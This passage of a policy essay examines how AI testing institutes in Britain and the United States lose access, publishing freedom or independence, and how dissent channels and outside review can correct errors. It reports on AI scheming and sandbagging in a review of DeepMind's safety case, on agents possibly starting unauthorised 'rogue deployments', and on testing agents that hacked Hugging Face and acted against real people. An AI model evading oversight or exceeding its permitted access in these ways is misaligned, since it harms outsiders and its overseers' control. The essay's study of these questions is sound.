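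The request was part of a wider pattern. Earlier in the year, according to Stan, the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A British institute that tests mostly American models can therefore do its work only if the American government allows it, and no British minister can guarantee that.

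An institute in this position has a motive to avoid annoying the people who control its access. AISI does not seem to have given in to that motive, since it sent the Prime Minister a blunt warning letter seven weeks after the reported reversal. But the letter was about AI in general. Publishing a report that one company's newest model was unsafe, while that company was deciding whether to share the next one, would be a harder test.

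### What the American centre publishes

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the story relied on several people familiar with the matter.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers, according to a letter of 26 June published by Senator Budd's office (2026).

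In that letter Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones. He did not object to the NSA's classified work, and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. Congress also began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

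ABC News reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too strong. On 17 July CAISI released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. NIST's list of the centre's output also includes an item on the next version, GLM-5.3, joint work with AISI, advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the draft guidance on measuring uplift.

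The most likely explanation is that the halt applied mainly to evaluations of leading American models. In 2024 the centre's predecessor and AISI published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since June 2026 the centre's assessments of individual models seem to have mostly covered Chinese ones, with American models included for comparison.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a centre tests ten Chinese and ten American models, finds serious weaknesses in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Readers will probably conclude that American models are safer, although the centre found no difference.

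### The security case for secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep some results secret. If they report that a model can break into a certain kind of network, criminals learn which model to use and which networks to attack. If they publish their test tasks, developers may train on them, even by accident, and later scores will mean little. ABC News contrasts AI testing with American car safety tests, in which government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public, but that data doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

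These reasons apply to some details much more than others. CAISI (2026) publicly stated that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop working cyberattacks, so officials evidently considered such a statement safe to publish about a Chinese model. They could fairly reply that GLM-5.2 was already on the internet and could not be recalled, so a public warning was one of the few defences left. An American developer can fix a closed model before releasing it, and an early report would only help attackers. That is a good reason to delay publication until the developer has had time to fix the problem, but not to keep the result secret permanently.

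The security argument for secrecy is weakest for the testing procedure. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's new process were confidential. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The exact pass mark may need to stay secret, because a developer could train a model to score just below it. But a hacker would gain very little from knowing who approves a result or how officials settle disagreements.

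Secrecy mainly hinders outsiders who might find a mistake. Aerosol researchers could trace the 5-micron error through old citations only because the guidelines were public. The main results of the Minnesota diet trial could not correct anyone's views during the 16 years they went unpublished. Under the American scheme, the Treasury and the two security agencies develop the classified hacking tests and set the threshold at which a model is covered, and the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. Very few people could notice if the tests or the threshold were wrong.

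### Changes of name and remit

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It added a team to study criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit, but the institute continued its work on loss of control, which later became one of its main concerns.

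The American change four months later went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It tells the new CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, their adoption and the state of international competition, and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. It leaves out the original institute's task of developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

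When the centre got its third name in September 2026, its official duties stayed nearly the same as in 2025, but it now has to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, had its new title by 30 September, the day after the president's order. The same order disrupted work at NASA, where Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, found employees worried by the rush to change the agency's communications and computer systems. The new term is also a poor one for a testing body, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A report on the risks of "super intelligence" could now be about an ordinary chatbot.

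When a government removes a subject from an institute's remit, the institute stops producing evidence about it, and people may later take the lack of warnings as reassurance. The government removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025 without any finding that AI systems were unbiased. A minister who saw no warnings about bias in AISI's later reports could easily forget that.

Unstable leadership has a similar effect, because a new director may drop work that takes years. According to ABC News, CAISI's director was fired in April 2026 within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others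 hope that the arrangement will bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

### Political override and error correction

A scientific body corrects an error when it changes its position because it has weighed the evidence better. A political override happens when a government uses its authority to change what the body concludes, studies or publishes, whether or not anyone has weighed the evidence better. Both can lead to the same position, and an override may turn out to be right. Parts of the American government's 2026 dietary guidelines and the FDA's new hormone labels are probably improvements, though officials bypassed the usual expert committees in both cases.

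A few good results do not show that overriding a scientific body is a good method. Suppose a body answers 80% of disputed yes-or-no questions correctly, and a government reverses 50 of its positions for reasons unrelated to the evidence. About ten of those reversals will be improvements and 40 will be mistakes, but the government's supporters will be able to cite ten real successes. If the body were right only 40% of the time, about 30 of the 50 reversals would be improvements, and the government would appear to have good judgment even though it had not examined any evidence.

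Politicians can decide against an institute without overriding it in this sense. Elected politicians have the right to decide how much the public should pay to avoid a possible harm. If AISI puts the chance of some disaster at 5%, a minister can accept that figure and still reject an expensive precaution. The minister overrides AISI only by making it report 1% or by preventing it from reporting 5%.

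Outsiders usually cannot see officials' motives, but they can look for signs of a real correction:

- The government names the new evidence, or the mistake in the old analysis, precisely enough for a critic to check it.
- It applies the same standard to findings it likes and findings it dislikes.
- The review came before the decision and could have gone the other way.
- The old position stays on the public record, with an explanation of why it changed.

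The request to keep models from AISI fails the first of these tests because the administration published no evidence that AISI's testing had put American systems at risk. Restoring AISI's access was a good result, but the reversal fails the same test. The public has no more reason to think that officials weighed the evidence in October than in September, and officials could change their minds again just as easily.

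CAISI's publication halt does badly on the second test if it exempted reports on Chinese models. The administration could answer this criticism by publishing a rule that applied to American and Chinese models alike, such as withholding results until the developer has had time to fix any flaws found.

Lutnick's decision to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" is harder to judge. The statement cites no test result or study, but a small institute has to set priorities, and in 2025 sceptics could reasonably argue that the evidence for some dangers from autonomous AI was weak. AISI's July incident was a good reason to look at the question again, and a government that had narrowed the remit because of the evidence would now be reconsidering it.

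### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy for lost access is a law that entitles AISI to test new models. This would end its dependence on developers' goodwill, but it would not necessarily have helped in September, because the obstacle was the American government. British law could have required an American company to share a model while Washington pressed the company to withhold it, and the company might then have delayed its British release. Compulsion could also make companies less helpful. A developer that cooperates willingly may switch off its filters and lend AISI its engineers, while one acting under orders may supply the bare minimum. The law should therefore guarantee basic access and leave room for voluntary agreements that go further.

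Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, which the national accreditation service could certify, and do more research on neglected subjects such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. This work is useful and no foreign government could easily stop it, though private testers would also need access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that supporting an industry would take AISI beyond its present remit, and they warn against overstretching its staff.

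A duty to publish after a delay would address most of the security case for secrecy. The delay should depend on how long secrecy is useful. Since open-weight models take about four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, a result published three months after a model's release would usually reach defenders before anyone could download a model with the same abilities. After seven months, secrecy would protect little except the details of attacks that still work. An official who wanted to withhold something for longer could be required to give a public reason and set an expiry date.

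The main drawback of a duty to publish is that a company that shares models voluntarily may stop if it knows the results will come out. The duty would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access. Testers might also write more vaguely if they know their reports will be public, and agencies could classify too much, as they often do.

Fixed terms would make it harder to fire a director for an unwelcome finding. If a director served four years and could be dismissed only for stated misconduct, the government would have to allege misconduct to remove them early. But fixed terms would also protect a bad director, and four years is a long time in AI. The government could still cut the budget or rewrite the remit, and in the United States the courts might not let Congress restrict the president's power to dismiss officials.

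A more modest remedy would be to require institutes by law to announce interference. An institute would have to say within a few days if it lost access to a model, was told not to publish or had a subject removed from its remit. AISI has already done this once voluntarily, when its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. The Americans have been less open, and the public learned of CAISI's publication halt from anonymous sources in a newspaper. An announcement would not by itself reverse the interference, but readers would know when it might explain an institute's silence.

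## Dissent inside an institute

An institute with full access to models and complete freedom to publish can still be wrong if the one employee who has spotted a mistake says nothing or gets no answer. A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to record disagreement and receive an answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants, has had one since 1980, the year after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Its engineers, much like AI testers, have to judge the chance of rare disasters from indirect evidence. The NRC has been unusually open about how badly the channel sometimes works.

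### How the nuclear regulator handles an objection

The NRC has one process for drafts and another for settled positions. The process for drafts is called non-concurrence. Before the agency issues a document, the people who wrote and reviewed it normally sign to show that they agree. Under rules that the NRC (2020) revised in November 2020, any of them can refuse:

1. The employee writes down the objection and a proposed alternative, normally within five working days of deciding to file.
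2. The employee's supervisor reads the form and can add comments.
3. The senior manager above the person due to sign the document takes charge and appoints a coordinator, who agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee.
4. If the employee has asked for a written answer, the coordinator drafts one. Everyone who was asked to approve the document sees the form, and those who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.
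5. The senior manager approves the response, and the document goes out, even if the employee still disagrees.

This process has no fixed deadline because its timing depends on the document's own schedule. If the employee comes to agree with the document, the official copy does not mention the objection, although the NRC keeps the form.

The Differing Professional Opinion programme handles disagreement with positions that the agency has already adopted. Employees and contractors can use it, and anyone who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file for them. The current rules, which the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023, set a target for each stage.

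| Stage | Target in working days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Manager decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The panel is the best part of the design. It normally has three members, one of them from a list the dissenter supplies. The chair usually comes from another office and can never be the dissenter's immediate boss or that person's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel must also ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

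But the panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. That person must explain it in writing but can reject all of the panel's recommendations. An office head can therefore be the one who decides whether a safety analysis they approved was wrong.

An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top career official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors cannot appeal. The agency aims to complete an appeal within 77 working days, and the official who hears it does not have to appoint a new panel.

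The person under challenge also partly controls publication. A dissenter can ask for the case file to be made public, but the official who decided the case has the final say over which parts to release. The NRC has a good rule for its own leaders, though. When staff send the commissioners a document that somebody has formally disputed, they must attach the dispute. The NRC also posts closed cases on an internal website, so colleagues can at least find out that somebody objected and what happened.

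### What happened to the people who used it

Few staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file formal dissents. According to *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, they used non-concurrence almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018, and the Differing Professional Opinion programme a little over three times a year. The agency had 3,000 to 4,000 employees in those years, so this is roughly one filing a year for every 200 employees.

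POGO found that policy changes and commendations were not uncommon outcomes of these filings. In 2019, for example, an employee who had objected to the NRC's handling of new types of reactor fuel lost at first, then appealed. The agency clarified its policies as a result, and its executive director thanked the employee for "critical thinking".

The process was slow, however. Most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, collected more than 400 complaints about the two processes. Oddly, the managers who decided the cases complained mainly about how long the process took, while the people who had filed them complained mainly about whether it reached the right answer.

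The worst findings concern harm to dissenters' careers. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported some negative consequence, such as losing responsibilities or being left out of meetings. In an earlier survey of people who had used non-concurrence, 75% said it had led to a worse performance rating. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who had filed three opinions, wrote of being excluded from working groups despite being the agency's expert on their subjects.

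These figures need some caution because there are only three cases a year, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about it. The surveys also measured what people believed had happened to them, and managers might have had other reasons for a poor rating. But a colleague deciding whether to file will hear the same stories and cannot check them either. In a wider survey of NRC staff in 2015, 20% did not believe they could raise a concern without fear of retaliation.

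The NRC already banned reprisals when staff gave these answers. One problem was that it left managers to enforce the ban, and some senior people disliked the programme. Troy Pruett, a director in one of the agency's regions, reported hearing executives call differing opinions "nuclear bombs".

Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes for years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals that circulated inside the NRC in January 2018, the month Pedersen retired (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). NRC leadership acted on seven of the study's nine recommendations, according to the agency's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. These included a neutral way to investigate claims of retaliation, a job the NRC gave to its human resources office. POGO thought staff might not see that office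 as neutral, since it may have been involved in the decision they are complaining about.

### Diplomats and shuttle engineers

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is simpler and weaker than the NRC's processes. POGO describes it as a way to report dissent, whereas the NRC's processes are meant to resolve it. A diplomat who disagrees with American foreign policy can write directly to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff and should get a reply within about 60 days, but there is no panel and no appeal. The people replying work for the person who set the policy, and several former diplomats told POGO that replies may simply restate it.

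The US State Department's Dissent Channel has carried only five to ten messages a year for most of its history. Diplomats have to win promotion or leave, so a reputation for being difficult can end a career. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had punished a labour officer in Australia for using the channel. The board cleared the officer's record, but the ambassador stayed in post for another three years.

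The department also kept the messages secret. Thomas Boyatt, who ran its work on Cyprus, wrote a dissent in 1974 arguing that American policy had failed to prevent a foreseeable disaster there. Congress demanded the memo, and the department supplied a version cut up and mixed with other text. The public waited more than 30 years for the original. By then it was too late to correct the policy, and later diplomats had missed the chance to learn from the argument when it could have helped them.

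A diplomat may write more frankly if the memo will stay private. In 2017, a dissent against President Trump's travel ban leaked. More than 1,000 employees had signed it, and the White House press secretary responded that they "should either get with the program or they can go". These are good reasons to withhold names, but much weaker reasons to withhold the argument and the reply.

NASA went further than either agency by changing who has the power to decide. While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing, which a piece of foam had struck during launch. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed all seven astronauts. The accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no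 responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

NASA now separates technical authority from the authority to run a programme, and an engineer who disagrees with a programme manager can take the dispute up a separate chain of command. This addresses the NRC's weak point, because the person judging the objection has no launch date to meet. It does not guarantee independent judgement, because technical managers trained in the same discipline can share a wrong assumption, as the WHO's infection specialists did with the 5-micron line.

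### Sincere and assigned dissenters

Many organisations try to get the benefits of dissent more easily by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Some of the devil's advocate groups knew that the person really held the assigned view, some knew that the person really disagreed with it, and some knew nothing about the person's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than all three kinds of devil's advocate group.

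The result is surprising for the devil's advocate who believed the argument, because that person expressed the same opinion in the same words as the sincere dissenter and differed only in having been assigned the role. A likely explanation is that people discount an argument once they know that somebody was told to make it. In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

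Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar effect in 2002 among employees and managers making a business decision. Groups usually look for information that supports their first choice, but real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

An appointed critic is still better than none. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that relied on an expert's recommendation. But all these experiments were short exercises in which dissenters did not risk their careers. They measured the quality of discussion or of answers to set problems, so they do not show how often a real agency would avoid a mistake.

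They do suggest that an institute should look for people who actually disagree before it assigns anyone to play devil's advocate. If AISI wanted to test its view of loss of control, for example, it would probably learn more from a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated than from a believer assigned to argue that it is. The NRC's rule that a dissenter can nominate a panel member also helps bring in real disagreement.

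### Handling weak objections

Most objections to a considered position are wrong, and an institute that fully investigated each one would have less time for testing. Harrison's answer was to let anyone file an objection and then vary the effort put into investigating it. The NRC's senior managers largely agreed that they should not make filing harder, because the worst outcome is that somebody with a correct objection keeps quiet. They wanted to be free to deal quickly with minor or repeated complaints.

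The 2023 rules adopt much of this. A dissenter must rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low. A group of experts called a "Tiger Team" can then advise whether the point is new and how large a panel it needs. The NRC can turn away a repeat objection unless it comes with significant new information.

Screening objections before reviewing them in full can save a great deal of staff time. Suppose an institute receives 20 objections a year, two of which are right, and a full review takes 45 working days of staff time. Reviewing everything would take 900 days, or about four full-time employees. If one expert first spends two days on each objection, and passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, about 5.4 objections a year go to full review. The total falls to 40 + 5.4 × 45 = 283 days, or a little over one employee. The institute would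 wrongly dismiss about one correct objection every five years.

Missing one objection in five years is quite acceptable if the dispute is over the wording of a report. But if the objection is that a test could harm outsiders, the institute should skip the first look and take any easy precaution at once.

An AI institute is unlikely to receive anything like 20 formal objections. At the NRC's rate, AISI's technical staff of just over 100 would file one every two years. Too few objections is therefore a more realistic worry than too many, although staff at a young institute in a disputed field may well have more to argue about than staff at a nuclear regulator. There is still interest in improving the NRC's system. In June 2025 former commissioners, managers and staff met to discuss the agency's culture and spent part of one of their four sessions on its differing-opinion process, according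 to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

### What AI institute staff can use now

Staff at AISI are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to give honest, objective advice. British whistleblowing law protects workers who report matters such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. Federal whistleblower law protects staff at the American centre. President Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science" also required agencies to provide for dissenting viewpoints in their scientific integrity policies.

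These rules work best against misconduct. Suppose a scientist at the American centre thinks a model has a 20% chance of giving novices serious help with a biological weapon, and the team's report puts it at 2%. Nobody has lied or broken a law. POGO explains that federal whistleblower law protects an employee who objects to a policy only if its impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people". Nearly every important question about AI risk is debatable in this sense, so the scientist would probably have no protection under that rule. A disclosure about a specific and substantial danger to public safety might qualify, but few people would risk their career on how a tribunal classifies a disputed probability.

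Recent laws on AI whistleblowing are mostly about companies:

- **California's SB 53** protects employees of AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to keep the person who reported informed.
- **The AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect people working for AI companies, including contractors, who report security flaws or violations of the law.
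- **The EU AI Office's reporting tool**, which opened in November 2025, lets people send the Office confidential evidence that a company has broken the AI Act.

These measures can still help an institute correct itself. For example, an engineer at a developer might reveal that a model behaves differently outside the institute's tests. But the measures do very little for an institute employee who thinks colleagues have misread the evidence.

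Neither AISI nor the American centre is known to publish minority opinions beside its findings. AISI does let its researchers disagree in public, which is a healthy sign. Many of its staff helped write the sceptical paper on scheming by Summerfield and colleagues. But that paper criticised a research field, and a minister reading an AISI assessment would not learn from the paper whether anyone on the team had objected to the assessment.

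### A recorded estimate and a dated reply

The easiest improvement would be to publish a minority estimate beside each major finding. Before discussing a result, each team member would privately write down a probability and a reason, to avoid an information cascade.

Suppose six people estimate the chance that a new model could break into a hospital network without help. Five say 2% and one says 40%, because the test stopped the model after a single attempt. The median is 2% and the average is about 8%. Both are reasonable summaries, but if a warning is worth giving above 5%, only the average would lead the institute to warn the hospital. The institute should instead report all six estimates, give the dissenter's reason, and state what result would change the dissenter's mind. In this case, it could easily check by running the test 50 times.

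Publishing individual estimates also protects dissenters a little, because recording a number becomes a routine part of the job. They don't have to file a special form or go over a manager's head. The institute can leave out names, though colleagues in a team of six will usually guess who dissented. Where the reasons are secret, the institute can often still publish the spread of estimates, which reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

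A company will quote the lowest of these estimates and a campaigner the highest, and a few employees may exaggerate to get attention. Asking the same people for forecasts that can soon be checked would help expose exaggeration. Someone who says 40% on hospital attacks could also estimate the chance that an open-weight model will pass the same test within six months. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would have some idea whose minority opinions deserve more weight, though accurate short-term forecasts do not prove that someone is right about catastrophes.

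A dissenter who wants more than a recorded number should be able to ask for a ruling. The judge should come from outside the team that produced the finding and have no responsibility for that team's deadline or budget. In a small institute, where everyone has worked together, the judge may have to come from a partner institute. The dissenter should be able to name one expert whom the judge must consult. If the team's manager refuses to follow the ruling, they should have to publish their reasons, with any dangerous details removed.

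The reply needs a deadline, and the NRC's is too long for AI. If an AISI tester had formally objected on 1 May 2026 to giving agents open internet access during hacking tests, the NRC's target of 135 working days would have made the answer due in early November, more than three months after agents took unauthorised action against real people. A limit of 30 working days would have required an answer by mid-June, about six weeks before the incident. The judge might have got it wrong, but AISI would have had to reconsider a judgement that it later said it had not revisited quickly enough.

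Some questions will take longer than thirty days. For those, the judge should publish a provisional answer on the due date, say what evidence is still missing, and set a new date. Meanwhile, the institute can publish the finding with the minority estimate attached, so that no one can block publication by objecting.

A review that the NRC commissioned in 2013 found that leaders' commitment was arguably the most important condition for a working dissent channel. Forms and deadlines can't create that commitment, but an institute could make indifference visible by publishing, each year, how many objections it received, how many it answered on time and how many changed a finding. It should also track dissenters' performance ratings and assignments for two years after they object, and give the results to someone outside their chain of command. The NRC learned about most of its reprisal problem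 from surveys, after the dissenters had already decided that speaking up had hurt them.

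## Review by outsiders

A dissent channel cannot help if everyone in an institute has made the same mistake. Catching such a mistake requires external review, in which people who do not answer to the institute examine its evidence and reasoning. In one of the best-documented examples, a committee of outsiders investigated the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, in 2010 after the panel had published an embarrassing error.

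### How the IPCC missed a warning about glaciers

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It had relied on a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation charity, without checking it properly. The mistake became a scandal in early 2010, soon after somebody leaked e-mails between prominent climate scientists. Neither affair undermined the evidence that people are warming the planet, but polls in Britain and the United States found that public confidence in climate science had fallen.

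That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. The Council invited academies around the world to nominate candidates and appointed twelve experts, and more than 400 people gave evidence. The Council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), came out at the end of August. The experts reviewed the IPCC's procedures but not its climate science, and the National Academies later took a similar approach to the American dietary guidelines.

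The committee could trace the glacier error because the IPCC had kept every reviewer's comment and every reply from the authors. Six experts had read the first draft of the passage without objecting. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the text contradicted itself by saying that the glaciers would probably vanish by 2035 and then that they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and changed nothing. Another reviewer cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain the papers.

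Outside experts had spotted the problem before publication, but nobody made the authors deal with it. The whole assessment had attracted 90,000 comments, and the lead authors had the final say over their own chapters. The IPCC appointed "review editors" to check that authors took comments seriously. But the scientists in charge of each report chose its review editors, so the committee concluded that even a stronger version of this system would not be truly independent.

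The committee recommended that review editors pick out the most serious objections, and that authors answer those in detail. It also wanted authors to document that they had considered the full range of scientific views, and to give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence. Some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements so vague that hardly any evidence could have refuted them.

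The IPCC acted on much of this quickly. In October 2010 it agreed to adopt guidance on uncertainty, sources that had not been peer reviewed, and handling possible errors, according to IISD (2010), which reports on environmental negotiations. In a press release, the IPCC (2012) said it had accepted most of the recommendations that month and finished putting them into practice in June 2012. It strengthened its review process, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and limited its leaders to one term.

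The IPCC was less keen on giving outsiders a permanent role. The committee had proposed an executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science. The IPCC created the executive committee, but the advisory members recorded at a March 2026 meeting were the IPCC's secretary and the heads of two of its technical units (IPCC, 2026). The IPCC seems to have left out the independent members.

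The IPCC is also supposed to review its own procedures every five years. When the review came up in March 2026, delegates discussed small improvements and then calls for a comprehensive review with no deadline, but agreed only to return to the subject at future sessions, "as appropriate". *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) describes the same meeting as stuck on the timetable for the next assessment. The IPCC reformed itself much faster in 2010, when outsiders were reviewing it and newspapers were covering the process.

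### Six reviewers and a safety case

AI companies have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, for two reasons:

1. A scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances to plan around them, and the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans.
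2. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on published documents.

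Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked what the case covered and whether its logic held. It drew up its own list of ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, and looked for real events that contradicted DeepMind's premises. The reviewers then judged how strongly each group of test results supported the conclusion. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate.

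Having reviewers read alone before they confer takes little effort and protects against information cascades. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a given flaw. If six people read independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. If five of them follow whoever speaks first, the chance is still 40%. In this review, the doubts from the first reading already included many of the problems that the team later set out in detail.

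For its first premise, DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which one bad change got past the normal checks without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

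These examples are good but not decisive. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also answer that its premise was about deliberate sabotage, whereas both examples were honest mistakes. But a saboteur who can pass off one bad change as an honest mistake doesn't need much stealth either, so DeepMind should at least have argued for the premise properly. The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

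They also found that the safety case left its most important terms undefined. It did not specify how much harm counts as severe, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model with access to the code behind Android or Search could do far more damage than one that a few researchers use for experiments.

The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The three counter-cases were objections to the reliance on these tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about DeepMind's working practices. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to show both that the aircraft passed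 its tests and that their organisation works safely.

The reviewers could not see how DeepMind monitored the model internally, which tools and permissions it had, or whether the company had made a fuller analysis of the hazards. Some of what they list as missing may therefore exist but be unpublished. They also judged the document by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or had meant it only as research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural bias in favour of their own argument, which is a good way to find flaws but a poor way to estimate the overall risk.

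Timing was a bigger weakness. DeepMind first published the underlying paper in May 2025 and meant its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The review is dated 27 April 2026, long after that period had ended. The reviewers found real problems, but too late to affect any decision about the model.

### What METR was allowed to see

METR, the evaluation organisation that AISI wanted to review its July incident, has had much better access than this. It reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents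 inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

The companies could not veto the report, and METR considered this a clear improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without outsiders knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its information.

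Silent withdrawal can mislead readers in the same way as selective publication. If two of six companies left after seeing alarming private results, the public would read a fairly reassuring report about the other four without knowing that two had left. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but readers have no way to check. Requiring METR to name any company that withdraws would solve the problem, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

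METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. That may well be true, but METR also acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relations with the companies, and said this had affected how hard it resisted removals. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

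METR's next big review was of an actual failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, and worked with METR and the research group Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the agents' behavior. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published the resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

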